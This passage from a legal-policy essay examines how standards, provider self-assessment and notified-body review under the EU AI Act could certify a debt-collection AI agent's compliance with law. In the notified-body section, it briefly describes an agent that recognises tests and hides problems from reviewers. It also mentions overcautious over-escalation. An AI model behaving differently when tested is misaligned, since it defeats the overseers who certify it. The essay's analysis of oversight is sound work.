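For biometric systems, standards also make self-assessment possible. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the provider must apply them fully, and that partial application still requires assessment by a notified body. If the collections agent inferred emotions from debtors' voices, its provider could therefore avoid an outside review by applying a complete set of standards.

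This rule is reasonable when a standard is so definite that the provider and an outsider would reach the same result by following it. But a vague standard also lets the provider avoid outside review. A provider could easily apply in full a requirement to "maintain a process for identifying the applicable law" and still have all the contestable judgments left to make. The companies whose experts sit on the committee would also benefit from a standard that is easy to satisfy. If a drafter copies the biometric rule into a legality mandate, a standard should replace the notified body only for the parts of the duty that the standard reduces to a test with a definite answer, such as whether a call is made within permitted hours.

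### Common specifications and codes of practice

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request, or deliver a standard that doesn't sufficiently address fundamental rights. It can do this only while the Official Journal contains no suitable standard and none is likely to appear there within a reasonable time.

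Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow a common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, but the Act has no such rule for standards. Once the Commission cites a standard that covers the same requirements, it must repeal the common specification.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission wrote that it wasn't planning any common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might also issue guidance to fill the gaps that late standards leave. For a legality mandate, common specifications may be more attractive than harmonised standards, because a public body that answers to Parliament and the courts would make the contested choices. But the Commission would need expertise in the debt law of every member state, which its AI staff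 presumably don't have.

Codes of practice are much weaker than harmonised standards. The AI Act uses them for providers of general-purpose models and for labelling AI-generated content, and industry usually helps to write them. Under Recital 41 of the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, their legal effect is limited and they give no presumption of conformity. For this reason, the regulation removed the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate, although it can still impose common rules if the labelling code is inadequate.

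A provider of a general-purpose model may rely on an adequate code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the authority doesn't have to presume that the provider complies. Lenders, agent providers and debt-advice charities could probably agree on a code for collections agents years before CEN and CENELEC finished a standard. In a dispute, a provider could use its adherence to that code only as evidence.

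### Which AI Act standards exist in late 2026

By early December 2026, EN 18286, on the provider's quality management system, was the only AI Act standard known to have gone through the whole procedure. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. It applied as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The Commission therefore took about three months to check the finished text.

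*Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), a notice from Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, gives the status of the other standards as of 10 July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
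| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public consultation until 16 July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation finished, new vote to follow |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, consultation expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September 2026 |

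JTC 21 is also working on a standard for conformity assessment itself.

The only cited standard, EN 18286, covers how a company manages quality, not how it designs its AI system. The Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering the design requirements in Articles 9 to 15, while Article 17 requires a quality management system. The 2026 amendment to Article 40 refers to a presumption for both groups of provisions, so the legislature evidently expects standards like EN 18286 to provide one. But a biometric provider can't qualify for self-assessment by applying EN 18286, because Article 43 makes that route depend on standards for the design requirements.

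The standards are late partly because the work began before the law was final. When the European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each covered. Because ISO/IEC 42001 was rejected, the committee couldn't simply adopt an existing text on quality management. Reaching consensus among experts from many countries is also slow.

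In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A month later, the Commission was still pressing the committee for "long-overdue" standards at its meeting in Copenhagen, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. Two drafts that were only due to enter consultation in September 2026 will almost certainly miss the target. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the committee until December 2027, when the first providers will need the standards.

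Engineers had a good deal of earlier work to draw on for these standards. A standard on obeying the law would have less to build on, so a legislature that made certification depend on one should expect to wait at least as long.

### What a law-following standard could contain

A standard could still cover much of the collections agent's assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality management standard as applying to every sector and belonging to a broader set of related standards. A standard for law-following could join that set and add four things.

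A harmonised standard would require the provider to keep a register, for each country, of the statutes, court rulings and regulators' guidance that the agent relies on, with the date of the last check. The standard could also set a maximum number of days between a change in the law and a retest of the agent. It couldn't list every member state's laws, but it could leave them to national annexes. The Eurocodes, the European standards for designing buildings and bridges, already do this, with each country's annex supplying values such as local snow loads. An annex for debt collection would supply permitted calling hours and time limits for suing.

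**Test methods.** The standard could prescribe the traits of the simulated debtors (confused, ill, angry, legally well informed) and the illegal instructions the simulated lender should give. The same agent may answer the same debtor differently each time, so the standard would have to fix the number of repetitions and accept a statistical result to make the test reproducible. To keep providers from training on the test conversations, the standard should describe how an assessor writes new ones instead of publishing a fixed set.

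Someone must also decide which of the agent's messages were illegal. The standard could require two lawyers from the country concerned to judge each message separately. They will nearly always agree about calling hours but often disagree about "undue pressure". If the standard discards the messages on which they disagree, the agent's score reflects only how well it follows the easy part of the law. It would be better to keep those messages and test whether the agent recognises them as doubtful.

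When an agent recognises a doubtful case, it should hold the message until a human lawyer has read it. Suppose again that 10,000 of the agent's million yearly contacts give it a real opportunity to break the law, and that lawyers would disagree about a fifth of those. The agent should escalate about 2,000 messages a year, or eight per working day, which is few enough for one lawyer to read properly. An overcautious agent that escalated 5% of all its contacts would send the same lawyer 200 a day, leaving a little over two minutes for each. The standard would therefore need to limit unnecessary escalations as well as missed ones.

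Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should normally not require the lender to employ a lawyer, because that concerns the company's resources. It could instead require the agent to hold the message until a human releases it, which is a requirement on the product. Standards can set requirements for companies where the legislation does, as with quality management, so a legislature that wants a qualified lawyer on duty should put this in the statute.

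For each risky contact, the agent would log the lender's instruction, the facts in the file, the legal rule it applied and whether it sent, refused or escalated the message. The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, could serve as a starting point. The log should be kept at least until the debtor's deadline to sue has passed, if data protection law permits that.

Meeting a harmonised standard would not settle whether a debt-collection agent's messages are unlawful harassment. Suppose the standard allows three messages a week. If the agent sends two courteous messages to a woman who has told it she is in hospital, a court may well find undue pressure. Five messages to a debtor who asked for daily updates while negotiating a payment plan would be harmless. A court looks at everything that passed between the two sides, while a standard has to rely on a few features that a tester can count.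 If three messages a week gave a presumption of legality, providers would also have good reason to set every agent to send exactly three.

### Can a private body write a standard for legality?

There is a more basic objection to such a standard, which goes as follows:

1. A presumption of conformity needs a standard that covers the requirement.
2. A standard that covers a duty to obey the law has to interpret the law.
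3. Interpreting the law is a task for the courts.
4. Therefore, a private standards body can't write a standard that gives a presumption of legality.

The premise about coverage is the rule in Article 40. The premise about interpretation holds for a duty to break no law, or to obey a list of laws, because a tester can't count violations without deciding what a violation is. The Commission's checklist for standards bodies also supports this premise, since it includes an instruction to avoid interpreting legal requirements. The Commission presumably had the AI Act's own requirements in mind, but under a legality mandate the agent would also have to comply with debt law.

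The premise about courts is too strong as stated, because compliance officers, regulators and private lawyers interpret the law every day. Courts have final authority over what the law means, and an objector has to show that a presumption of conformity would take that authority from them.

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), a contractor had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the contractor blamed a mineral in the rock. The parties disagreed over a harmonised standard for such material, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret a document written by a private body. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. So if CEN defined "undue pressure" in a cited standard, the courts could interpret the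 definition and would have final authority over its meaning.

The judgment's reasoning is less helpful to a legality standard. The Court treated the standard as a measure implementing legislation, strictly governed by the directive's essential requirements and monitored by the Commission. This fits the principle from *Meroni* (1958) that EU institutions may give outside bodies clearly defined executive powers but not a wide discretion. An essential requirement on the strength of building materials leaves engineers a technical question. But writing a standard for "obey the law" or "avoid undue pressure" is hard to describe as implementation, because the standards body has to decide how much distress a lender may cause to get its money back.

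Courts would also rarely get the chance to correct the standard's interpretation of the law, since few disputes over sums like €900 reach them, and if a debtor did sue, the other side could cite a published standard in its defence. The interpretation is provisional in theory, but it could govern millions of messages for years.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused because CEN holds the copyright and sells them. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to read the standards that form part of EU law. A debtor or debt-advice charity could therefore demand to see a cited standard on collections agents.

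The ruling doesn't make the drafting process public. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that the judgment doesn't require disclosure of drafts, minutes and experts' contributions, because they are not part of EU law. The public could read the definition of undue pressure without being able to find out who had argued for it.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a campaign group, argues that the technology industry dominates AI standard-setting and is writing the rules for its own products, including rules meant to prevent violations of fundamental rights. The group later complained to the Ombudsman because it wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who draft the standards and to make consultants name the clients they represent.

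The Commission replied that standards need people with industry expertise, and cited a 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. But some "independents" may be the consultants whose clients the group wanted to know about, and a count of members doesn't show who has time to write the text. To support some balance, the EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation about €366,000 for their work on standards of every kind, though the Commission accepts that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

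The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more transparent. This offers some reassurance about standards for logging or cybersecurity. To review a standard on debt collection, however, the Commission would have to judge whether the text treats debtors fairly under many national laws, and nobody has tested whether it can do that.

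Defenders of a standard can reply that it need not interpret the law. The standard would prescribe how to find the applicable rules, how many lawyers judge each test message and when the agent must escalate, but it would leave the meaning of undue pressure to the law. This reply works for most of the contents described above, but it narrows the presumption of conformity. A provider that followed the method would be presumed to have a proper compliance process, and perhaps to have measured its agent's violations properly, but there would be no presumption that the agent obeys the law.

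Even a standard that covers only test methods involves choices that aren't technical. Someone has to set the acceptable rate of illegal threats and decide how many simulated debtors are ill or speak the language poorly. A committee can hide a lenient policy in those numbers more easily than in a definition. The legislature, or the Commission through common specifications, should therefore set the pass marks, and the standard should specify how to measure against them.

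### What a certificate would prove in a later lawsuit

Suppose the agent has passed its assessment, and the woman in hospital sues the lender over the two messages. The court will decide under national debt law whether they amounted to undue pressure. The certificate, or the declaration if the provider assessed the agent itself, doesn't settle this because it covers the agent's design and general performance. Even if the assessor correctly found that the agent breaks the law in fewer than one contact in 10,000, the agent may still send nearly 100 illegal messages a year, possibly including those she received.

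*James Elliott* supports this separation. Under the construction directive, material that met the harmonised standard was presumed fit for use. The Court of Justice held that this presumption didn't bind a national court deciding whether the rock sold met the quality Irish sales law required. It also held that the standard didn't bind the national court on how to prove a breach of contract. The ruling concerned a contract for building materials under an older directive, but a court would probably reason the same way about an AI agent, unless the legality mandate provided otherwise.

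The certificate matters more if the woman sues the provider for negligence, because the question is then whether the provider took reasonable care. Passing an assessment that included cases of seriously ill debtors would be good evidence of reasonable care, but if the assessment covered only healthy debtors, the certificate would be poor evidence, and her lawyer could ask why the provider left out such an obvious case. The certificate is also weaker evidence if the provider has since changed the agent or if the law has changed.

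The court may find the records behind the certificate more useful than the certificate itself. If the log shows that the agent escalated the second message and the lender's employee released it after ten seconds, the provider has a strong defence and the lender is more likely to be held liable. If the provider's test reports show that the provider knew the agent ignored illness and sold it anyway, the reports will help the woman's case.

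EU product liability law is similarly one-sided. A revised directive makes producers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant proves that a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm she suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Compliance creates no presumption in the producer's favour, although the court takes safety requirements into account. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss, so a debtor whom the agent frightened into paying a debt she didn't owe would have to rely on other law.

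A legislature can give certificates more weight than this. If it made them a complete defence, debtors would bear the losses whenever an agent was wrongly certified. If it gave them no weight, providers would have less reason to pay for a demanding assessment. A middle course would be a rebuttable presumption that the provider took reasonable care, limited to the version of the agent, the countries and the kinds of violation that the assessor tested.

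## Self-assessment by the provider

Suppose a legislature adds a duty to follow the law to the AI Act, combining outright bans, maximum rates and reasonable measures. Suppose it also puts the collections agent under self-assessment, like systems for recruitment or credit scoring. The provider would then follow Annex VI, the Act's procedure for internal control, which requires three checks and is only a few sentences long. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, checks the technical documentation against the design requirements, and verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system under Articles 47 to 49.

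### The three checks in Annex VI

Article 17 requires written procedures on matters including legal compliance, testing, data management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. For the collections agent, these should name the lawyer who follows debt law in each country, set a deadline for retesting after the law changes, and block the release of any version that hasn't passed its tests. The provider should also check that the procedures work in practice, according to VDE's *Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), guidance from a German technical association. It could, for example, trace the response to the last change in country B's debt law from the lawyer's notice to the retest. A file is weak if its manual describes arrangements that don't operate in practice, such as a compliance committee that has never met.

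The second check concerns the technical documentation. Annex IV requires it to describe the system, its development, its risk management and its known limits, and to include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Annex VI requires the provider only to examine this information, not to run new tests, so the outcome depends on tests that the provider's own engineers chose earlier. For the collections agent, strong and weak documentation might differ as follows.

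| Part of the file | Sound entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Illegal instructions that lenders are likely to give, including hints such as "do whatever works", with the safeguard against each | A contract term under which lenders promise to obey the law |
| Test reports | Enough conversations in each country to support the claimed rates, with every failure and every case on which the lawyers disagreed | 200 conversations with cooperative debtors and no failures |
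| Results by group | Separate rates for debtors who are ill or speak the language poorly | One average |
| Logging | A sample log that lets a reader reconstruct why the agent sent a particular message | A statement that the agent keeps logs |
| Human oversight | The number of messages each reviewer receives per day, and the time available for each | A statement that a human supervises the agent |
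| Instructions for the lender | The countries and types of debt that the tests covered, and those they didn't | A ban on illegal use |

A contract term is a poor entry because the Act's risk management rules extend to reasonably foreseeable misuse. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Some lenders will foreseeably push the agent to break the law despite the contract.

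In the third check, the provider compares the file with what its staff do. The file might describe version 4.1 of the agent, which has a filter that blocks threats of court action. Lenders might be using version 4.3, from which an engineer removed the filter because it also blocked lawful reminders. The provider is best placed to notice this because it has the code and the release history. A weak file gives no version number, so nobody can make the comparison.

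Annex VI doesn't require the checker to be independent of the people who built the agent. EU product law already has a stricter model. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the EU's general set of assessment procedures, from which most product laws draw, provides for an accredited in-house body in some cases. A legality mandate could likewise require a separate unit, with its own accreditation, to sign off the tests. The draft standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, may also help. According to VDE, it will list the evidence required for each of the Act's requirements and provide report templates. It is mainly for notified bodies, but a provider could use the same list to assess itself.

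### The declaration, and who can ask for the file

In the declaration of conformity, the provider identifies the system, states that it complies, lists any standards it relied on and gives the name and function of the person who signs. For most products, a bare statement of compliance is enough because the requirements are the same wherever the product goes. A declaration about obeying the law should also state the version of the agent, the countries whose law it covers, the violations the provider tested for and the rates it measured. Otherwise, a lender in another country might reasonably believe that the declaration covers that country's law too.

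The provider then affixes the CE marking and registers itself and the system in a public EU database. Under the Act's 2024 text, the entry for a system such as a credit scorer includes the declaration and the instructions for use. A debt-advice charity could read both, but the test reports and the rest of the technical file stay with the provider, which must keep them for ten years.

A market surveillance authority can demand that file. It can also obtain logs, training data and test data, and the source code if its other checks are not enough. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get the documents they need for their own work. A debtor has no such right. If she sues, a court may order the provider to disclose evidence, but she needs a plausible case first, and the best evidence for it may be in the file.

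The 2024 text sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a provider that fails to meet its obligations, which include a correct conformity assessment and declaration. The maximum fine for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. These fines apply to the company, and the Act doesn't set a penalty for the person named on the declaration, although national fraud laws may.

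Whether this deters a false declaration depends on how often authorities check. Suppose the provider has a turnover of €10 million, all from the collections agent, and an authority examines one provider in fifty each year and always detects a false declaration. The largest possible fine is €300,000, so the expected fine for lying is at most €6,000 a year. Honest testing would cost €75,000 if two lawyers each spent five minutes on each of 3,000 risky messages, at €150 an hour. But the authority can also take the agent off the market, which would cost the provider its whole turnover, an expected loss of €200,000 a year. For a small provider, the main deterrent is therefore the threat of withdrawal, which works only if the authority is willing to carry it out.

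### The case for trusting the provider

The provider knows its agent better than any outsider. It has the training data, the records of past failures and the instructions that lenders have given. It can run tens of thousands of simulated conversations overnight and repeat them for each new version. If it releases a version every two weeks, an outside reviewer who needed three months for each would never catch up. The provider can also judge sooner than anyone else which changes are substantial enough to need a new assessment.

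Self-assessment is also cheap, which matters most to small companies, and it makes the provider clearly responsible. If the agent breaks the law, a provider that certified it alone can't blame an outside reviewer. US carmakers certify their own vehicles on much the same reasoning.

All of this assumes that the provider uses its knowledge honestly, accepts that the duty applies to it, and faces consequences for signing a false declaration. Other self-certification schemes give some evidence on each assumption.

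### Invented products and the Energy Star label

Energy Star is a voluntary US label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy ran it in 2009, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested it covertly. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, then submitted 20 invented products with false data on energy use.

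Energy Star certified 15 of the 20 products submitted by fake companies, rejected two and hadn't answered about the other three when the investigation ended. One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials told the investigators that probably nobody had read the description, because an automated system checked only for implausible efficiency figures. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When an official queried a dehumidifier that seemed too efficient, the fake company confirmed the figure by email and the programme accepted it. Two of the fake companies received purchase enquiries from real businesses that had found them on the Energy Star website.

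Four of the 20 products needed verification by a third party. The programme rejected a ventilating fan after officials asked the testing institute, which had never seen it. It also rejected a light bulb that lacked certification from a designated laboratory. But it certified an air cleaner after the company confirmed by email that it met a safety standard, without asking the laboratory. It never answered about the fourth product, a string of lights. The programme certified 14 of the 16 products that needed no outside verification and rejected none of them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a third-party requirement helps only if somebody contacts the third party.

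The GAO test is limited evidence against Annex VI. The investigators set out to deceive, so their results don't show how often real manufacturers lie or make mistakes. They also didn't test the controls on products already on sale, although earlier reports by federal inspectors had found those controls weak, and the EPA said it tested only high-volume products after sale. Finally, a fake company has nothing to lose from a false signature, while the collections agent's provider has customers, assets and a reputation to lose.

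Internal control under Annex VI is in one respect weaker than the failed Energy Star scheme. Energy Star officials could reject an application, but under Annex VI no official receives the file before the agent goes on sale. Officials told GAO that a warning on the Energy Star forms about false statements had some deterrent value, but the investigators pointed out that it cited the wrong part of the US Code and appeared on only some of the forms.

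Energy Star later moved to third-party certification. Wendt, in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, links the overhaul to the embarrassment of the GAO report. The report was not the only cause, since an EPA plan from December 2009 already provided for independent tests of most kinds of product before certification. Outside testers make it harder to get a fictitious product certified, though they also have a conflict of interest when the manufacturer pays them.

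A lie about a refrigerator is also fairly easy to expose, because anyone with a meter can measure its electricity use. Competitors do this, and their complaints led the Department of Energy to act against a large manufacturer. A competitor could also buy access to the collections agent and test it, but if the competitor found messages it considered undue pressure, the provider could answer that its lawyers disagreed. A declaration of "reasonable measures" is closer to an opinion than to a measurement. Fear of exposure will therefore best keep a provider honest about the parts of the duty with definite answers, such as calling hours.

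### Laboratory tests with a manufacturer's signature

The EU and the US differ on whether toy manufacturers may verify their own products. Under the EU's Toy Safety Directive, the manufacturer analyses the toy's hazards, from small parts to chemicals, and then either verifies the toy itself or uses a third party. Self-verification is allowed only where harmonised standards cover the toy, according to Compliance & Risks' *Global Toy Safety Regulations* (2025). The manufacturer signs a declaration taking responsibility, which it must keep for at least ten years according to Portail Qualité's *Toy Safety in the EU*, a guide from Luxembourg. US law requires a third-party laboratory to test every children's product. The US consumer safety regulator has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide, according to its guidance, CPSC's *Third Party Testing*.

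Counts of dangerous toys found in each market don't reliably show which procedure works better, because they also depend on how hard inspectors look, which chemical limits apply, and how many toys come from sellers who ignore the procedure altogether. A market with better inspectors could easily look more dangerous. Buying the same kinds of toys at random in both markets and testing them against the same limits would give better evidence.

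Under the US arrangement, the laboratory does the testing but the manufacturer or importer still issues the certificate, so outside testing doesn't have to reduce their responsibility. Since July 2026, importers of most regulated consumer products have also had to file their certificates electronically with customs, which gives the authorities a record of who has certified what. A legality mandate could copy both features. An independent laboratory would run the simulated conversations, using debtors and instructions that the provider hadn't seen, and the provider would sign the declaration and file it along with the test results.

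Testing by an outside laboratory would work less well for an agent than for a toy. A laboratory can measure the lead in paint with the same method for years, but it would have to update its tests for an agent as the law changes and as the agent becomes better at recognising them. The laboratory would also need lawyers. Still, outside testing would remove the weakest feature of Annex VI, which is that the provider designs its own tests and examines the results.

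### When the provider decides that the duty doesn't apply

A provider can avoid signing a false declaration by concluding that it doesn't have to sign one. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, leaves a similar decision to employers. Those that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools each year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results. But each employer decides whether its tool falls under the law. A tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers using identical software can therefore reach opposite answers, depending on how each describes its own decisions.

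*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what job seekers could see of the result. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the finds and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 26 employers that answered the letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample was mostly companies that hire graduates of one university, and the students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent only to applicants.

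The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring its duty. They call this "null compliance". Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. If half of the 267 used a tool covered by the law, about one in ten of those complied. If only a tenth used one, about half of those complied.

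The published audits reported suspiciously good results. Only nine of the 386 ratios comparing how groups fared were below 0.8, the level below which US practice treats a difference as a possible sign of discrimination. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit may have been legally prudent, because although Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, a bad figure could help someone bring a discrimination claim.

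The collections agent's provider would face a similar incentive. A debtor's lawyer could later use any illegal message the provider records in testing, so the provider's own lawyers may prefer that it keep few records. A statute could reduce this pressure by barring the use of a recorded failure as evidence of negligence if the provider corrected it before release. The provider would still be liable for any failure that reached a debtor.

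The city's enforcement didn't make up for the gaps. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's audit of the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. In a set of 32 published bias audits, the department found one problem and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Self-assessment depends on later checks like these, so an authority that can only confirm that a document exists would add little assurance beyond the provider's signature.

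Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, providers make a similar decision about their own systems. A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Jacobs and colleagues describe this as covering systems with a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a human has already completed or preparing an assessment. As with the New York rule, the answer depends on how much weight people give to the system's output, which the provider may not know because those people work in the deployer's office.

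The EU's rule has better safeguards. Under the 2024 text, the provider must document its reasoning before it sells the system and register it in the public database, so an authority can see who has claimed the exemption. The authority can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the requirements. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. If the collections agent scored debtors' creditworthiness, it would be profiling them, and its provider couldn't use Article 6(3).

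The provider could more easily avoid these requirements by describing the score as a tool for deciding whom to call first. Whether a system is on the Annex III list depends on its intended purpose, which the text published by Osborne Clarke defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. If deciding whom to call first isn't an evaluation of creditworthiness, the agent falls outside the list, and the provider doesn't have to document or register anything. An authority could dispute the description, but it would first have to learn that the agent exists, which puts it in much the same position as the students in New York.

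A legality mandate should therefore define its scope by facts an outsider can check, such as whether an agent sends messages to consumers on behalf of a business and how many it sends. The mandate could require all providers of such agents to register, including those that claim an exemption, who would give their reasons in a sentence or two. The authority would then know how many such agents there are and could examine a random sample of the exemptions.

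### Accurate statements that leave out the doubt

A provider that accepts the duty can still give a misleading picture without lying. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, but that it didn't yet believe the pace had doubled.

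METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, could compare this with a private version of the report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions of the report differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

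The public sentence wasn't false, because it matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers didn't learn how close that estimate was to the line or how unsure the company was. An outside reader can sometimes get a provider to revise such a text. In a review of the same section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version along the lines it described.

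Anthropic's report wasn't a conformity assessment, and the company chose to give METR access, but the public still can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report on the company's more recent progress, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR's estimate of the recent pace of progress is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

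The same thing could happen with the collections agent. Suppose the statute allows illegal pressure in at most 2% of risky contacts, and the provider's tests give an estimate of 1.9%, with a plausible range from 1.2% to 2.9%. The provider could truthfully declare that its best estimate is below the limit, although the agent may well exceed it. The statute should require the declaration to give the estimate, the range and the number of tests, and should say which end of the range has to meet the limit. If it's the upper end, this provider can't sign until it improves the agent or runs enough further tests to narrow the range.

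## Review by a notified body

A notified body reads the file that the provider would otherwise keep to itself, can test the agent, and can refuse to certify it. Under current law, the collections agent would need this review only if it used biometrics, such as inferring fear or anger from a debtor's voice, and its provider hadn't applied a complete set of standards. If the agent needed a review because it inferred emotions, and the legislature had amended the AI Act's design requirements to include a duty to follow debt law, the same reviewer would have to judge both the voice analysis and the legality of the agent's messages.

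### From application to certificate

*Annex VII*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help site, sets out the procedure. The provider files two applications with a notified body of its choice. The first covers the quality management system and lists every AI system developed under it. The second covers the agent and includes its technical documentation. In both, the provider declares that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, so it can't seek two reviews at once and use the more favorable result. It can still apply to a second body after a refusal, although Article 45 of the Act requires notified bodies to tell one another about the certificates they refuse.

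The notified body audits the quality management system against Article 17 and gives the provider a reasoned decision. Auditors can work from the quality management standard, EN 18286, which according to CEN-CENELEC turns the legal requirements into practical processes that can be verified. For the collections agent, auditors would check the same procedures that the provider checks in self-assessment.

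When it turns to the agent, the reviewer's access widens in steps:

1. It examines the technical documentation.
2. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if necessary remotely.
3. It can demand further evidence or further tests from the provider.
4. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
5. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters, subject to the law on trade secrets and intellectual property.

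The reviewer's own tests are the largest improvement over self-assessment. A reviewer could test the agent with simulated debtors and illegal instructions that the provider has never seen, and could keep them secret for reuse in the next review.

The notified body gets access to the model too late to check whether an agent meets a duty to follow the law. An AI henchman that recognises tests will show no problems in its documentation or in any conversation it identifies as a test, so the reviewer may never have grounds to claim that the other means of assessment were insufficient. The rules could grant access from the start, at least where the agent might commit serious offences. The benefit would be limited, because methods for finding such a disposition inside a model are still immature.

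The company that sells the collections agent may not hold the model's parameters either, if it built the agent on another developer's general-purpose model. Annex VII doesn't specify who must give the reviewer access. The European Union's amending regulation requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider that expects a review should include the reviewer's access in that agreement.

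If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate that identifies the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and states any conditions. If the agent fails, the body must give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying. This rule might cover an agent that learned its manner from recordings of abusive human collectors, in which case adding a filter wouldn't be enough for the provider to reapply.

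### Surveillance, withdrawal and appeal

The provider must tell the body about any change that could affect the agent's compliance or its intended purpose. The body then decides whether to issue a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it can visit the provider's premises and retest the agent. Jacobs and colleagues consider this surveillance essential. They argue that a single inspection of a system whose behaviour is hard to predict is inconclusive, and that a company must be observed over time to see whether it follows its own procedures. Self-assessment under Annex VI includes no equivalent surveillance.

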